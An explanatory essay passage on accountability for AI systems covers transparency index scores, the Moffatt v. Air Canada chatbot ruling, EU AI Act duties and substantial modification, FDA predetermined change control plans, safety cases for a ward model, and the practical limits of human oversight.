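A deployer that builds on somebody else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) depends on what the supplier publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes a log of changes to its model, a procedure for retiring old versions and reports of security incidents.

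The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so customers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization.

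The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the fall does not measure how much more secretive companies became, because the indicators also changed. The researchers made many of them stricter, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing specific information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

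Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time, so the scoring seems fairly consistent. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The Index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into replying. It also measures disclosure, not safety. A company could gain a point by publishing an evaluation with terrible results, and IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its model makes fewer mistakes than Midjourney's.

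The Index covers each company's main model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but those companies have since released several newer ones.

### Are people harder to audit?

A common reply is that human decision-makers are at least as biased and much harder to check, and the hiring study gives this some support. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models, to see what would have happened if each had applied for every kind of job. Even the least successful applicant would have got a recommendation from 52 models. Hundreds of recruiters could not assess the same 1,000 people without fatigue, memory or the knowledge of being watched affecting their answers.

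Kline and colleagues, whose earlier work the hiring study reanalyses, had to send 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies to study employers from the outside. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.6% for pymetrics, because the jobs and measures differ and some of the companies probably used screening software too. But the human process was clearly not free of bias, and detecting that bias took a huge effort.

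The reply holds when auditors can rerun the exact model, the model gives the same output each time, and someone has kept the inputs and knows each person's group. The hiring study met most of these conditions, but only because pymetrics signed an agreement to share its data with the researchers and give up any power to veto their findings. The researchers still got results for only 939 of the 1,000 applicants, because pymetrics had changed its systems over the years.

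When a clinic uses an agent built on a supplier's language model as a receptionist, auditors may be unable to reproduce or trace its decisions. The agent can act differently on each run, the supplier may have withdrawn the model version that made the decision, and the clinic may have deleted the logs. Auditors couldn't rerun a human receptionist's decision either, but they could interview the receptionist about it.

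## Laws, rulings and safety cases: who answers for a changing system

If an AI receptionist cancels a patient's cancer check-up, the patient will want somebody to answer for it, even if nobody can reproduce what the receptionist did. At least four organisations may have contributed. A data supplier provided some of the model's training text, a developer trained the model, an integrator wrote its instructions and connected it to the calendar, and the clinic deployed it. Each has only part of the information, and the clinic may not know that the model changed the week before.

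Conventional software also has long supply chains, but once CrowdStrike's engineers found the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values, the mistake was clearly CrowdStrike's. Responsibility is harder to assign when a newer language model follows an integrator's old instructions too literally, because the developer has improved its model, the integrator's instructions used to work, and the clinic has changed nothing.

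### An airline and its chatbot

Customers can often avoid the question of who answers for a changing system by claiming against the company they dealt with. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

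The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The fares and charges listed in the ruling actually imply C$670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$20 to an arithmetic slip.)

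The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so a company that prepared its case more carefully might have done better.

The Air Canada chatbot case may not involve a learned model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and in 2022 many such chatbots followed human-written scripts. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. On this reasoning, a company is responsible for the information its website gives customers, whatever software produced it, so the use of AI makes little difference to a customer's claim.

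AI could make more difference when a tribunal decides whether a company was careless. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, without examining how the airline had tested the chatbot. Suppose another airline shows that its chatbot answered 3,000 test questions correctly, and that the wrong answer was a rare failure nobody could have predicted. A tribunal would then have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care. This ruling doesn't address that question, or whether the airline could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier.

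### What the EU's AI Act requires

Moffatt could get compensation only after something had gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets duties that companies must meet before and during use. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into service.

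The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the requirements as a response to risks "inherent to AI systems", including bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. EU lawmakers agree with NIST that AI brings difficulties of its own, but neither measures how large they are. Most of the duties correspond to a problem that engineers or researchers have documented.

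| Duty | What the Act requires | Difficulty it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test before release | No complete specification to test against |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use training and test data that meet quality criteria | Wrong labels and unrepresentative records |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Decisions that nobody can reconstruct |
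| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Supply instructions that cover performance and known limits | Buyers who can't see how the provider trained or tested the system |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Errors that nobody predicted |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Keep performance at an appropriate level throughout the system's life | Distribution shift and sensitivity to small changes |
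| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Drift and silent failures |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Failures that companies keep to themselves |

The ward model would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The points program might not count as AI, since the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the types of AI that inspectors may assess under the 2026 amendment include expert systems, which usually apply rules that people wrote. The EU's medical device law covers both programs either way, so for a hospital, the Act adds duties for the learned model on top of rules that already apply to conventional software.

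The Act leaves the hardest choices to the provider. Article 9, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires tests against metrics that the provider has defined in advance, much like the thresholds that replace a specification in Alenezi's account, but it gives no figures. The maker of the ward model could promise and deliver 90% sensitivity even if four in five alarms were false. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German technical association, describes a new standard, EN 18228, that turns Article 9 into a structured process. Such a process can lead a provider to examine false alarms, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable.

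Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also ensure any input data they control is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser to such companies, reports that many deployers wrongly assume compliance is the vendor's job.

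The blank oxygen field shows that the division can be hard to apply. The hospital's nurses stopped filling in the form, and input data is arguably the hospital's responsibility. But the provider's pipeline turned the blanks into zeros, and a provider that manages foreseeable risks should expect blanks. The record system's supplier, which moved the field to a second page, may have no duty under the Act.

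The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it, ten if somebody has died, and two for widespread infringements. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes. This is sensible for learned models, because refitting one without keeping the old parameters can destroy the evidence. But the deadlines only start when somebody notices the incident, which may never happen with a silent failure. For medical devices such as the ward model, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers report deaths and injuries under the separate rules for devices.

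### A hospital that becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing the system. Suppose the hospital buys a ward model from a company that had it assessed for adults on general wards. The hospital's data scientists then refit it to local records and start using it for teenagers too.

1. The change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding teenagers does the latter.
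2. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the hospital becomes the provider of the modified system, and the company stops being its provider.
3. The hospital has to arrange a new conformity assessment, and takes over risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.
4. The company must give the hospital the technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out these duties and added fines for breaking them.

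This puts responsibility on the organisation that made the change, which seems fair, but a hospital may have neither the staff nor the money to do a provider's job. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that, under EU guidance on product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This helps less with a refitted model than with the points program, because after a refit the hospital would have trouble showing that any of the old results still hold.

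Companies are also exempt from the duty to help if they have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption could hardly apply to the maker of the ward model, which is already high-risk, but it could apply to the maker of a general chatbot. If a clinic ignored such a restriction and used the chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first, the clinic would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with no right to the information it would need to have the system assessed.

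Many changes are harder to classify. Schnurr asks about routine retraining on newer data of the same kind, a customer who lowers a cut-off through the vendor's own settings, and a vendor that replaces the underlying language model. Lowering the ward model's alarm level from 30% to 20% changes no code and no parameters, but it changes how many patients the model misses and how many false alarms the nurses get. Whether it counts as substantial depends partly on what the provider wrote in the original assessment. A provider can therefore save its customers a lot of trouble by describing a wide range of settings and updates at the start, if it can show that the system is safe across all of them. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in lighter rules.)

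### When no single change is substantial

Schnurr also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses that estimate to help suggest anaesthetic doses. On the ward, System C monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse, with a more sensitive alarm for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

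The maker of System A then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose that System C uses its more sensitive alarm when the estimated risk is above 30%, and that the recalibration lowers the estimate for a certain kind of patient from 32% to 28%. These patients now get the less sensitive alarm, so System C will miss more of them, even though their condition is the same, System A has improved and nobody has changed System C.

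Legally, the update to A is probably not a substantial modification if its maker planned for it, and C has not changed. No one would have to reassess either system, although the combination is now less safe for some patients. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the maker of System C may not know that the hospital has connected it to System A. The hospital knows, so it is best placed to test the whole chain after each update.

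This could happen with conventional programs too. If System A were a program that scored patients by adding up points, and its maker changed a rule, C's alarms would shift in the same way. But the maker could list exactly which patients would get a different score.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, identifies a similar gap for general-purpose models. A company can fine-tune such a model (train it further) without changing it enough to become the provider of a new one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must then ensure that the modification complies with the Act, so perhaps nobody will update the model's documentation.

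### Rules that do not apply yet

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Many were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the ward model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, which the amendment did not postpone. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those it did postpone, so the reporting duty seems to have little to apply to before December 2027.

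One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Authorities presume that a company following an official "harmonised" standard meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how providers should manage quality. The others, including those meant to clarify phrases like "appropriate accuracy", were still in development. EU countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

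The slow progress is only limited evidence that it is hard to write down what a safe AI system must do. Committees are often late for reasons unrelated to the subject, and these had to cover many industries at once.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed those demands. Lawmakers partly agree about the burden, since the amendment describes compliance as heavier than expected. Raposo is right that a later date doesn't decide how many false alarms are acceptable or whether retraining is a substantial modification. Still, the delay has some value if the missing standards arrive in time, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what the authorities wanted. The delay also leaves patients and job applicants without these protections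 for longer.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the dates. The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and its maker can keep selling copies of the unchanged design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) This is reasonable for most products, because an unchanged pump stays about as safe as it was, but a learned model can get worse without any change to its design because the patients change. A private hospital could keep an old ward model running for years without any of the new duties, while a competitor that carefully redesigned its model would have to meet them all.

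### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law addresses updates more directly. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

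A plan for the ward model might allow its maker to refit the model once a year to new records from the same kind of ward, using the same inputs. The maker could release the new version only if it had at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on patients whose records were not used to fit it, and did no worse than the current version in any age group. Extending the model to teenagers or adding a new type of sensor would fall outside the plan and need a separate application.

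This suits learned models because the regulator approves a method of updating and its limits, rather than every new set of parameters. The limits need careful wording, though. If each version may be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points without breaking the plan. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

A model that falls short of the limit can also pass by chance. Suppose a refitted model has a true sensitivity of 83%, and the limit is 85%. If the test includes 200 patients who got worse, the model has about a one-in-four chance of passing. If the maker tries five such versions, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a bigger test.

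The EU has a close counterpart. Under the Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment, and a specific rule applies this to systems that keep learning after release. Schnurr notes that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Neither the American nor the European rule helps with a change nobody foresaw, such as a new strain of flu that makes the planned test misleading.

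### A safety case for the ward model

A provider that wants approval, whether for a system or for its future updates, has to explain why its test results justify confidence. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. For the ward model, one small part might look like this:

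- **Claim:** On this hospital's adult wards, the model raises an alarm for at least 80% of the patients who get worse within a day.
- **Evidence:** The model ran silently on 8,000 patients. Of the 400 who got worse, it flagged 340, or 85%. The true figure could plausibly be from about 81% to 88%.
- **Argument:** The trial used live data from the same wards, so it is a good guide to the near future as long as the model, its inputs and the mix of patients stay about the same.

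Writing the argument down makes it easier for a critic to see what the hospital is taking for granted and to challenge a particular step. For example, the argument depends on the patients staying similar, which may not hold in winter. A full safety case would also have to address the patients the model misses. The hospital might claim that nurses will find them on their usual rounds, but nurses who trust the alarm may check less often, so this claim would need its own evidence.

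Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional safety-case method depends on conditions that AI systems often lack, such as a precise specification and repeatable behaviour. A traditional safety case, once finished, mostly held until the next design change. Developers of modern AI discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no certain right answers to test against. The owner of an application may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

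They propose that developers keep the safety case up to date, connect its claims to live measurements, and rely more on statistics and comparison than on strict deduction. The hospital could set a rule that the claim above lapses if measured sensitivity falls below 80%, if the supplier changes the model, or if the share of patients over 70 moves outside a set range. Somebody would then have to make the case again or switch the alarms off. The rule would have the same weaknesses as monitoring, such as outcomes that arrive late and treatment that makes correct alarms look wrong.

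The proposal also includes claims that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. On the ward, testing this would mean running the points program and the learned model on the same patients, a comparison that most research on this subject lacks. Lee and colleagues warn that the older method may never have been formally certified, so a model could be no worse than the points program and still not be safe enough.

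The contrast with traditional engineering is partly a matter of degree, because existing safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which shows that people can apply it to a real system. The trial doesn't show whether systems with such a safety case cause less harm, and a well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence.

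### Can human oversight carry this much weight?

Much of the Act depends on a person catching what the other safeguards miss. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what naming this bias explicitly means in law. A provider can meet a duty to make people aware by putting a warning in the manual, but people who know about a bias can still have it.

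Time is a more basic limit. If the receptionist has to approve all 200 of the booking agent's changes each day, and checking each one properly takes two minutes, the work takes nearly seven hours. If the clinic allows half an hour, the receptionist has nine seconds per change. With an error rate of 1%, about 198 of the 200 changes will be fine, which gives the receptionist little reason to stay alert. A better agent would cause less harm overall, but each remaining error would be harder to catch.

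More encouragingly, doctors who used the TREWS sepsis system agreed with only 38% of the alerts they judged, so they were not approving everything. But they were trained to recognise sepsis and could examine the patient, whereas a receptionist may have no independent way to tell whether a patient needs an earlier appointment.

But those doctors were responding to alerts. A nurse can override a false alarm but gets no alert to question when the model misses a patient. Epic's first sepsis model missed about two-thirds of septic patients in the Michigan study, and reviewing its alerts more carefully would not have found them. The interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions may not help much either. In the X-ray study at Stanford and Hanoi, heat maps barely indicated which alarms were wrong.

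It is also hard to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle this requirement. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. To find out whether staff would notice a wrong prediction, the hospital could plant known errors in a simulation and count how many they catch. Even if a nurse caught all 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the nurse's chance of missing one is probably below one in ten. People also tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested.

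For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. If each person misses 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same false match only 4% of the time. But a close lookalike may well fool both, just as separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The Act lets governments waive this rule for police and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

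A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Oversight seems most useful where overseers see few cases, have their own evidence and can undo a mistake, and much weaker as a remedy for a model that nobody has tested properly. It can also shift the blame, because if the receptionist approves a wrong cancellation after nine seconds, the provider can point out that a person agreed to it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", but it doesn't specify how much time they should have.
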